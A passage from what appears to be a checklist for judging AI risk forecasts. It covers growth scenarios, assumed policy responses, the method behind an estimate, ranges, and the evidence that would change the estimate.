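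3. *Growth scenario.* Look for the probability of slow and fast progress and for the risk in each. If there is only a total, two people who agree on it may disagree about everything else.
4. *Policy response.* Check whether the forecaster assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are or that they react to warnings. Abaluck's sample forecast, for example, specifies that a company releases a named model without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse.
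5. *Method.* A gut feeling, a survey median and a formula with guessed inputs can all produce 10%. For a survey, check who answered and whether they gave percentages or odds.
6. *Range.* Ask for the lowest and highest values the forecaster would defend, whether the inputs can vary together, and which kind of average produced the headline.
7. *Evidence that would change it.* A useful estimate comes with something observable in the next year or two that would raise or lower it, and by roughly how much.
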